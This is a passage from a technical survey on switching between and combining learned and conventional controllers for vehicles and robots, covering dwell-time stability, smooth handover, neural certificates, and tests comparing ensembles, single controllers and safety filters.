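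Delays in the loop raise the minimum average dwell time. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, a 2026 paper on switching between control architectures, calculates a minimum of 1.30 seconds for its example without delay. Delay slows the decay between switches, and a delay that halved the decay rate would double this minimum to 2.6 seconds. The stability guarantee in Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* similarly requires both a limit on delays and a long enough average dwell time.

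One compromise is to let the supervisor switch to the fail-safe controller at any time, but then keep that controller in command for longer. If both controllers stabilise the plant, a cycle with one early exit multiplies the state by at most κ·κρ^τ, so the fail-safe controller needs about twice the normal dwell time. With Nakamura and colleagues' constants, that is 14 steps instead of 7.

### Smooth handover

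A better handover can reduce the disturbance that makes a dwell time necessary. Many controllers have an internal state, such as the accumulated error in a PID controller. If the speed error stays at 1 metre per second for a minute while a PID cruise controller is on standby, its accumulated error reaches 60 metres. With an integral gain of 0.05 per second squared, the controller would then take over with a command for an extra 3 metres per second squared, more than the car in the MathWorks example can deliver.

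A simple way to prevent a jump in the command at the handover is to reset the new controller's accumulated error so that its first command equals the old controller's last one. Control engineers call this bumpless transfer. It doesn't guarantee that the loop stays stable.

Paxman and Vinnicombe instead choose the controller's internal state to minimize the disturbance after the switch. For a linear loop, they write this disturbance as a quadratic function of the plant's and controller's states, so the best initial controller state is a fixed matrix times the plant's state. With suitable matrices, such resets can guarantee stability under any switching pattern.

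The two controllers in the spring example have no internal state to reset, so Paxman and Vinnicombe rebuilt them in a form that has internal states and stabilises the plant under any switching pattern. The pattern that had made the plant unstable no longer did, but the state took more than 50 seconds to settle. Adding the resets made it settle much faster, even when the controller had to estimate the plant's state.

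They also report an earlier result by Hespanha and Morse, who showed that engineers can always implement a family of stabilising controllers for a linear plant so that the loop stays stable under any switching pattern. The implementation contains a model of the plant, so engineers who know a linear plant well can avoid switching instability without a dwell time. The method is less useful for ensembles meant to cope with a plant that changes in unknown ways.

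### Learned controllers and unfamiliar states

Engineers can find a Lyapunov function for a linear loop by solving a matrix equation, but they have no equally simple method for a neural network. The method in *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) learns a Lyapunov function together with a single controller, and then has to verify both formally. Engineers could estimate κ and ρ from simulations, but the simulations may miss the largest possible growth, and underestimating κ makes the dwell time too short.

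Training can also leave a specialist unprepared for a handover. A specialist for icy roads trains on ice, where it learns to approach bends slowly. If it takes over from an asphalt specialist just before a bend, the car may be going much faster than it ever did in training. A safe command may still exist, but the network has had no chance to learn it.

In *SAC-MoE*, D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025) argue that choosing the right specialist at every moment is not enough. They trained one controller for each of two versions of a simulated vehicle, then placed both versions in different parts of one environment. A supervisor always selected the correct controller for the current region. Over 200 runs, the switching controller earned less reward than one of the specialists did on its own. In the worst case, the vehicle got stuck at a boundary because each specialist steered it back into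 the other's region.

Their alternative is a mixture of experts in which the gate and four experts learn together on tracks with several surfaces. The gate blends the outputs of two experts at a time and receives no information about the surface. In a racing simulation, D'Souza and colleagues compared this mixture with two single networks and with three specialists whose supervisor was given the surface. The table shows the share of 200 runs that ended in a crash.

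| Surfaces on the track | Switching between specialists | Single network, trained on one surface at a time | Single network, trained on mixed surfaces | Jointly trained experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High friction | 89% | 11% | 2% | 0% |
| Low friction | 19% | 64% | 100% | 81% |
| Low and medium | 100% | 100% | 82% | 24% |
| Low and high | 100% | 100% | 97% | 67% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 73% | 40% |

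Switching doesn't cause all of the specialists' failures on mixed tracks. The high-friction specialist trained at a friction of exactly 1.0 and crashed in 89% of runs when friction varied between 0.8 and 1.0. A better specialist might have failed less often on the mixed tracks too.

The single network that trained on one surface at a time crashed in every run on mixed tracks, even though it never handed over control. This suggests that the main problem was a lack of training on changes of surface rather than the use of separate networks.

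The low-friction specialist was much safer than the jointly trained experts on a uniformly slippery track. The joint experts also crashed in every run on mixed tracks when training drew all track layouts equally often. The results in the table come instead from training that usually chose the layout with the lowest recent reward.

A simulation of a two-legged walker gives clearer evidence about transitions, because each of its two specialists was tested at the friction it had trained on. The figures are average distances over 100 runs.

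| Friction | Switching between specialists | Jointly trained experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 throughout | 39.5 m | 32.5 m |
| 0.1 throughout | 13.1 m | 22.7 m |
| Both, in different places | 8.8 m | 28.5 m |

With specialists, the walker covered less ground on the mixed surface than on either surface alone. With joint experts, its distance on the mixed surface was between its distances on the two single surfaces, but it covered about 18% less ground at high friction than it did with specialists.

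To keep separate specialists, engineers could start some of each one's training runs from states recorded under the others. They can also plan the transition itself. *Sample-Based Hybrid Mode Control* (Liu, You and Abraham, 2025) describes a method that simulates changes to a schedule and keeps those that improve the predicted performance. Each change specifies a controller, a starting time and a duration. With 3 controllers and 50 time steps, there are 3,825 such changes, compared with 3⁵⁰ complete schedules. The method got a real four-legged robot from standing on two feet to a handstand by way of a jump. Its convergence proof assumes that the model predicts the plant exactly, and even the best schedule that single changes can find may be unsafe.

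### Certificates for switched neural controllers

Researchers have begun to train neural networks as Lyapunov functions for switched systems. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2026) trains one function for each mode, meaning each way the system can behave between switches. Each function's value must fall while its mode is active, and at a switch the new mode's function must have a lower value than the old one's. A solver then searches for states that break these conditions, and training continues with any it finds until none remain.

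This method limits where switches may happen instead of how often. In one example, two linear loops are each stable, but unrestricted switching between them can make the system unstable. When each switch is allowed only in a small region of the state space, the method finds functions that satisfy all the conditions. The proof leaves out a small area around the target, so it shows that the state gets close to the target and stays close, but not that it reaches the target.

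Huang and colleagues give four examples, each with two state variables and two or three modes, and none with a neural controller. A drone needs twelve state variables to describe its position, velocity, orientation and rotation. They leave designing the controllers and the switching rule together to future work.

Verification of single learned controllers has gone further, but the benchmarks are still simple compared with a real car or drone. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) calculates a set that contains every state the loop can reach. If this set includes an unsafe state, the method looks for an earlier step where another command would have avoided that state, and changes the controller only in that part of the state space. It repaired unsafe controllers for cruise control, a two-dimensional docking task and a two-dimensional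 car.

Applying this approach to an ensemble would mean following the possible states through every switch the supervisor might make. With four controllers and ten opportunities to switch, more than a million sequences are possible. A verifier can merge similar states to reduce the work, but merging enlarges the calculated set of states, so the verifier may reject a safe ensemble. A minimum dwell time would reduce the number of sequences, but the supervisor would again have to wait longer before replacing an unsuitable controller.

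## Tests of ensembles against single controllers

Formal proofs have so far covered only small switched systems, so the evidence for larger ensembles comes from tests. The strength of that evidence depends on which single controller the ensemble is compared with.

- If that controller is the ensemble's own best member, the test shows whether combining controllers adds anything.
- If it is a generalist trained on as much data as all the members together, the test shows whether several controllers were a better use of the effort than one.
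- If the ensemble can fall back on a fail-safe controller, the single controller needs the same one. Otherwise the fail-safe controller alone may explain the improvement.

### Hybrids of hand-made and learned controllers

In 2022, Song and colleagues also built hybrids for four of their nine simulated systems: cruise control, an engine's fuel control, a water tank and a chemical reactor. Each hybrid combines a hand-made controller with a learned one. One version averages their commands. Two others choose between them at random, one every 0.1 seconds and the other every second. The last switches by scenario, using a hand-written rule. For example, it may use one controller while the error is small and switch to the other, which recovers faster, when the error passes a threshold.

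The researchers tested every hybrid with the same four falsification algorithms they had used on the single controllers, again with 30 trials each. The fuel controller fails if the air-fuel ratio deviates more than 20% from its target, and the other systems have similar limits. The table shows the number of trials, out of 30, in which the most successful algorithm found a violation. Of the learned controllers, it includes only the one that was hardest to break.

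| System | Hand-made | Best learned | Average of both | Random, every 0.1 s | Random, every 1 s | By scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 16 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Fuel control | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Water tank | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | 11 |

In 14 of the 16 cases, the hybrid was harder to break than the hand-made controller, but no hybrid was harder to break than the best learned controller. This was clearest in the reactor, where the searches never broke any of the three learned controllers but broke the scenario hybrid in up to 11 trials and the hybrid that switched every second in up to 30.

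The reactor's hand-made controller probably explains this, because every algorithm made it fail in at least 28 of 30 trials. A hybrid that puts this controller in command for a second at a time gives it long enough to cause a violation. When the hybrid chooses at random every 0.1 seconds, neither controller stays in command for long, and a plant that responds slowly behaves much as if it received the average of the two commands.

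Song and colleagues nevertheless recommend switching by scenario. They also scored the hybrids on average error, maximum error and recovery from disturbances, and conclude that switching by scenario did best in most cases. For the reactor, the hand-made controller had the smaller average error and the learned one had the smaller maximum error, so a good switching rule could in principle combine both strengths. The falsification results show that switching can also introduce the weaker controller's failures.

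A hybrid might still protect engineers who don't know which learned controller is best. The searches never found a failure in one of the three learned fuel controllers, but they found failures in each of the other two in up to 30 trials. But engineers could learn which controllers fail by running the searches on each one alone, without building a hybrid.

The test has two limitations. The researchers wrote the switching rules after seeing how the single controllers performed on the same systems, which favours the scenario hybrids. Also, a zero in the table does not prove that a controller never violates its specification.

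### Combinations of learned controllers only

*SIEGE* (2023) tested ensembles of learned controllers on five simulated systems. It compared the individual controllers with six ways of combining them: averaging, majority voting, two rules that rank actions by their predicted effect on the specifications, and two versions of a trained coordinator. The ensembles did better than the individual controllers, and the coordinators did best on the main specifications.

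The rules depend on very accurate predictions. *Semantics Abstraction*, a supplement to the study, describes tests on two of the systems, each with nine less accurate prediction models. One system has separate specifications for a ball and a plate. When the prediction error for the plate reached about 0.0034, less than 0.2% of the score range of −1 to 1, the plant met the plate specification only about 75% of the time. Errors of similar size in the ball's predictions had much less effect. Engineers therefore cannot set one accuracy requirement for all specifications.

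The comparison with individual controllers doesn't account for the coordinator's extra training, which happens after its members have finished learning. A fairer comparison would use a single controller that kept training for the same additional time. Without that, the results show that the coordinator improves on its members, but not that an ensemble is the best use of the additional simulations.

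### Fifteen controllers for a simulated car

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested larger ensembles on two driving tasks. In the steering task, the car violates the specification if it leaves its lane for more than 30 simulation steps. In the urban task, it must also avoid other cars and pedestrians, and each network proposes a speed as well as a steering correction. Each test consists of 500 simulated drives of 300 steps, and the score is the share of drives without a violation.

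The researchers compared their contextual monitor, which selects the controller with the lowest estimated risk, with two ways of blending controllers. The first is a fixed average that weights each controller in inverse proportion to its mean squared error on about 450,000 images. The second is a mixture of experts, whose weights can change with the conditions. The researchers also tested a version of the monitor that uses a neural network instead of the logistic model.

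A preliminary test examined whether the monitor could learn to select controllers at all. The monitor chose among four narrow controllers, on drives limited to the conditions in which they were trained. Its score levelled off at about 80% after about 200 training simulations. It chose the expected controller between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the training run. Many of its other choices were harmless, because the two controllers for heavy rain performed almost equally well.

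The main tests used 15 controllers at a time.

| Controllers and test conditions | Steering task | Urban task |
|---|---|---|
| 15 narrow controllers, tested in the conditions where they trained | Averaging failed in over half of the drives. Selection scored about 30 points higher, and up to 80% with the fail-safe controller. | Averaging failed in almost 90% of the drives. Selection scored about 30 points higher, and up to 70% with the fail-safe controller. |
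| The same 15 controllers, tested in the full domain | Without the fail-safe controller, every method failed in over half of the drives. | Without the fail-safe controller, every method failed in over half of the drives. |
| 15 broadly trained controllers | Averaging scored slightly higher than selection without the fail-safe controller. | With better-trained controllers, selection scored higher than both kinds of blending. |

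The 15 narrow controllers come from five combinations of weather and time of day, each with three distances to the car ahead. In any one condition, most of them therefore receive images unlike those they were trained on. A fixed average gives these controllers as much influence as they have in the conditions they were trained for. Selection can exclude them, which explains why its advantage was largest here.

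Selection lost this advantage when the same controllers had to handle the full domain. The mixture of experts scored slightly higher than the monitor on the steering task and the same on the urban task.

With broadly trained controllers, the members were so similar on the steering task that choosing between them made little difference. The monitor did slightly better than the average only when the researchers accepted a false-alarm rate of 10% or more. The mixture of experts did much worse than either, perhaps because it had overfitted or needed different training settings, so its result may not apply to mixtures of experts in general.

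The comparison between selection and blending is also confounded by a difference in training data. The monitor learned from 1,000 simulated drives, each with a record of whether the car violated the specification, while the researchers set the blends' weights using images and their correct outputs. A small average error on images does not guarantee a safe drive, because a few large errors at an intersection may matter more than thousands of small ones on a straight road. A mixture of experts that learned from violations might have done better.

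Luque-Cerpa and colleagues also tried boosting, which trains models in sequence, with each giving more weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The first controller learned the steering task well. The other 14 overfitted the few images that remained difficult and degraded the combined commands, so this ensemble did much worse than the other ensembles. Smaller networks, which should overfit less, did not solve the problem in a second test with 100 drives. Making controllers different from one another therefore does not help if it makes most of them bad.

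### Why scores from different rows are not comparable

The table doesn't establish whether narrow controllers are better or worse than broad ones, because the test conditions change along with the controllers. In the first row, the car drives only in conditions its controllers were trained on. Most conditions in the full domain are new to them. A score of 80% on the easier set may reflect less skill than 70% on the harder one.

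The first two rows contain the same controllers, so the drop between them shows the effect of gaps in coverage. The researchers did not test a generalist in the conditions of the first row, so the results don't show whether specialists are worth having where they do cover the domain.

The second and third rows are closer to a fair comparison because both cover the full domain. On the steering task, the broadly trained controllers did far better, and variety in the training data mattered more than its amount. Each broadly trained controller had roughly 90,000 training images from all conditions, about as many as each narrow controller had. The narrow controllers had about 1.35 million images between them and still failed in most drives.

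This comparison is still unfair to specialists, because the narrow controllers trained under only five of the 14 combinations of weather and time of day. A fair test would divide all 14 combinations among them.

On the urban task, the broadly trained controllers also improved with more images. Part of the difference between scores from before and after the increase in data is therefore unrelated to how the ensemble combines its members.

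### Fifteen controllers or one

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues tested the choice between one controller and several more directly by comparing 1, 5 and 15 broadly trained controllers. The single controller also had a monitor and the same fail-safe controller, so it was a Simplex system with one unverified controller. They tested all three systems on drives with the same random seeds. Using 15 controllers raised the score on the steering task by only 3%.

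Part of this difference could be chance. Suppose the single controller succeeds in 90% of 500 drives and the ensemble in 93% (invented figures). If the two were equally good and all drives were independent, a difference at least this large would occur about 9% of the time. Using the same seeds for both makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the gain is still small at best.

The ensemble also had 15 times as much training data. A single network trained on all 1.35 million images might have matched or beaten the ensemble. Performance on the urban task improved after the researchers added images, which suggests that more data can help these networks considerably.

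The ensemble's much lower rate of false alarms is a stronger argument for it than its small gain in safety. A car with fewer false alarms spends less time driving slowly, so the ensemble improves optimality.

Some of the drop in false alarms may come from overconfidence, because the lowest of 15 risk estimates tends to be too low. But the car did not violate the specification more often as false alarms fell, which suggests that overconfidence was not the main cause.

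### How much the fail-safe controller contributes

The fail-safe controller can make any supervisor look good if it takes over often enough. With narrow controllers on the urban task, selection alone succeeded in roughly 40% of drives, and adding the fail-safe controller raised this to as much as 70% at a false-alarm rate of 30%. As a rough calculation, suppose a supervisor handed 30% of drives to a perfect fail-safe controller at random, without looking at the conditions. It would rescue 30% of the 60% that would otherwise fail, and the score would be

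40% + 0.3 · 60% = 58%

Eighteen of the 30 points can be gained without any knowledge of the context, so the remaining 12 better measure how well the monitor recognises danger. The real fail-safe controller may be imperfect, and the monitor would then account for more of the 30 points.

The researchers' comparison of training methods shows the same problem. They trained a neural-network monitor on randomly chosen drives and a logistic monitor on the drives where its estimates were most uncertain. On the urban task, the neural network overtook the logistic monitor's score as they raised the confidence required to trust a controller. At that point, the neural network had a false-alarm rate of about 47%, while the logistic monitor raised no false alarms. Choosing by score alone would therefore have favored the monitor that repeatedly handed the car to the fail-safe controller unnecessarily.

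The blends had no fail-safe controller, so only the scores without it give a fair comparison with selection. Engineers could add one to a blend, for example by switching to it when the members disagree strongly. Ramakrishna and colleagues' miniature car already slowed down when its members disagreed strongly.

False alarms are also the only indication of how much performance the ensembles lose, because the score does not include speed or travel time. A car that drives very slowly through the city but stays in its lane gets a perfect score. The driving tests therefore provide much more evidence about coverage than about the optimality gap.

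### Ensembles of safety filters

An ensemble can also act as a safety filter, which checks another controller's commands and replaces any that look unsafe. In *Learning Ensembles of Vision-based Safety Control Filters*, Tabbara and Sibai (2024) tested whether several learned filters detect unsafe commands better than one.

They used 57,000 recorded images from simulated drives, some of which end in accidents. For each accident, they labelled the commands during the last five frames before the collision as unsafe, and nearly all other commands as safe. Each filter uses one of two ready-made image networks, VC1 or CLIP, and one of three training methods. There are five filters for each combination, so the largest ensemble has 30 members. The ensemble accepts a command only if more than half of its members classify it as safe.

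The researchers also trained two larger single filters to check whether ensembles do better only because they have more parameters. The deeper one has about eight times as many parameters as an ordinary filter, and the wider one about ten times as many. The table compares the ensembles with filters that use VC1 and a training method called iDBF. The figures for single filters are averages over several training runs.

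| Filter | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands caught | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 30 filters, both image networks | 77.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| Vote of 15 filters, VC1 only | 70.2% | 81.3% | 75.7% |
| Single filter, ordinary size | 75.7% | 71.1% | 73.4% |
| Single filter, deeper | 88.8% | 50.5% | 69.7% |
| Single filter, wider | 94.9% | 38.8% | 66.8% |

A less strict filter accepts more safe commands but also misses more unsafe ones, so neither of the first two columns is enough to judge a filter on its own. The ensemble of 30 is clearly ahead on the average of the two. The second image network adds more than three points, which supports the idea that members should differ in more than their random starting values.

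This is one of the few comparisons in which the single controller or filter learned from the same data as the ensemble. Tabbara and Sibai suspect that the larger filters overfitted because the data set is small. If so, the ensemble's advantage could shrink with more data. The larger filters also had only about a third as many parameters as 30 ordinary filters combined.

The comparison uses the average result of the ordinary filters, not the best. Their results varied by about seven percentage points between training runs, so a single filter from a good run might come close to the ensemble. But engineers who use a vote don't have to find out which run produced the best filter.

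Running 30 filters on every image takes a lot of computation, so Tabbara and Sibai tried running two first and using the full ensemble only when those two disagreed. Two filters of similar ability disagreed in about 22% of cases. This method avoided most of the computation. It accepted 77.6% of safe commands and caught 75.8% of unsafe ones, with the latter figure about five percentage points lower than the full ensemble's.

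In another test, the filters were trained on images from four simulated towns and tested on images from three others. The vote still made fewer errors than the average filter, but for one training method the reduction in errors on commands shrank from 2.4% to 0.9%. For another method, it fell only from 10.7% to 9.4%. The towns look different but have similar accidents, so this is a mild test of new conditions.

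Even the best ensemble would be hard to use in a car. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of commands are unsafe. Out of 1,000 commands, the filter would stop 8 of the 10 unsafe ones, but it would also stop about 228 safe ones, so around 97% of its interventions would be unnecessary. The unsafe commands come from the last five frames before a collision, so the filter may catch one too late to prevent the crash. Tabbara and Sibai tested recorded images, and only a test in a running control loop could show how often this would happen.

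### Learning used only to tune a simple controller

A learned controller can also help without directly controlling the process. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) used one to find good settings for a PID controller. The researchers work for Liveline Technologies, which sells AI for manufacturing.

Their plant is the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation with features of many industrial processes, such as delayed effects and conflicting goals. The controller has to bring an output from 50 to a target of 70 while using little energy and causing little wear. It has three commands, called velocity, gain and shift. An ordinary PID controller handles only the first, so the other two stay at their neutral value of 0. The reward at each step is

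r = −[ ((70 − output)/10)² + 0.005 · energy use + 0.005 · wear ]

The researchers trained 50 networks with each of three learning algorithms, for 35,000 steps per network, and tested every network in one run of 200 steps. The best network, trained with the TD3 algorithm, had learned to hold the gain at −1 and the shift at +1, the ends of their ranges, and to steer with the velocity alone. Gu and colleagues then fixed the gain and shift there and tuned a PID controller for the velocity.

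| Controller | Total reward in the test run |
|---|---|
| PID with neutral gain and shift | −291.56 |
| Best TD3 network | −204.92 |
| PID with the settings that TD3 found | −203.46 |

The tuned PID controller thus matched the best network and reduced the total cost by about 30% compared with the ordinary PID controller. It also avoided a weakness of TD3 training, in which some of the 50 networks learned bad behaviour and one drove the output to 100 instead of 70. Engineers could find and discard such networks before use, so the test does not show that the best network would be less reliable in operation than the PID controller.

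The researchers did not test a simpler alternative, which is to try every combination of settings. Three values each for gain and shift (−1, 0 and 1) give nine combinations. Trying 100 PID tunings for each, in runs of 200 steps, would take 180,000 simulation steps and find the same settings, while the 50 TD3 networks took 1.75 million steps. Learning would be more useful where the best settings lie somewhere inside a large range or change with the conditions.

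The result is a single controller, not an ensemble, and it only had to reach one target from one starting point. It shows that a simple controller can be close to optimal in one context, but not that it can cover many. The test also has no safety specification. The lesson for engineers is that a specialist may contain a simple idea they can move into a controller that is easier to inspect.

### Simulation and unequal budgets

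All these tests used simulation or simulated images. This may favour specialists, because controllers that fit the simulator closely can fail on the real plant, as Ferede and colleagues' racing drones did without randomization. An ensemble of such controllers could have the same problem, and so could its supervisor, which learns each controller's risk from simulated drives.

Evidence from real machines is stronger for single controllers than for ensembles. Eschmann and colleagues flew one network on ten different drones. Hardware tests of ensembles have been smaller and harder to interpret. In Ramakrishna and colleagues' tests on a miniature car, for example, the effect of blending is hard to separate from the effect of slowing down for curves.

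A fair comparison also needs equal training budgets. For the steering task of Luque-Cerpa and colleagues, engineers could train one larger network on all 1.35 million images, give it the same fail-safe controller as the ensemble, and train its monitor on the same 1,000 simulated drives. They would then test both systems on the same 500 drives.

The single controller should also receive the same information as the ensemble. The contextual monitor gets the weather and the distances to cars and pedestrians as numbers, while each steering network gets only a camera image, so some of the ensemble's advantage could come from this extra information. A generalist given the same numbers might learn to change its behaviour with the weather and need no supervisor.

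When researchers did include a generalist, the results depended on how they built the ensemble. In D'Souza and colleagues' racing simulation, on tracks with all three surfaces, a single network trained on mixed surfaces crashed less often than an ensemble of separately trained specialists but more often than an ensemble of jointly trained experts.

### How many runs a safety claim needs

With 500 runs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of about 5 points. The 30-point gain from selecting among narrow controllers is therefore far too large to be chance, but cases where one method did "slightly" better than another could be due to chance.

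This margin covers only the randomness of the drives. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues trained three monitors for each test, but only one set of 15 controllers for each kind of ensemble. Another set trained the same way might be better or worse, and more drives with the same controllers would not show how much such sets vary.

Safety claims concern much rarer events. If a system has a violation rate of p per run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a perfect test:

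p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For n = 500, this is about 0.6%. If each run lasts 50 seconds, as in the cruise-control specification, a car could pass the test without a violation and still average one about every 2.3 hours. None of the driving ensembles came close to zero violations.

To show with the same confidence that violations occur less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers would need 30,000 hours without a violation, or about 2.2 million runs of 50 seconds. Comparing two good systems also takes many runs. If a single controller violates the specification in 1% of runs and an ensemble in 0.5%, engineers would need about 4,700 runs of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

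Improvements at high failure rates may not carry over to such low ones. When a controller fails in half of its drives, a supervisor can prevent many failures by avoiding the conditions where the controller is obviously bad. The last few failures of a well-trained ensemble are more likely to have causes that all its members share, so selecting another member does not help.

Random drives also find rare failures inefficiently, as the falsification of Song and colleagues' cruise controllers showed. A similar search on an ensemble could vary the weather and traffic to push the supervisor back and forth across a switching threshold that random drives may seldom reach.
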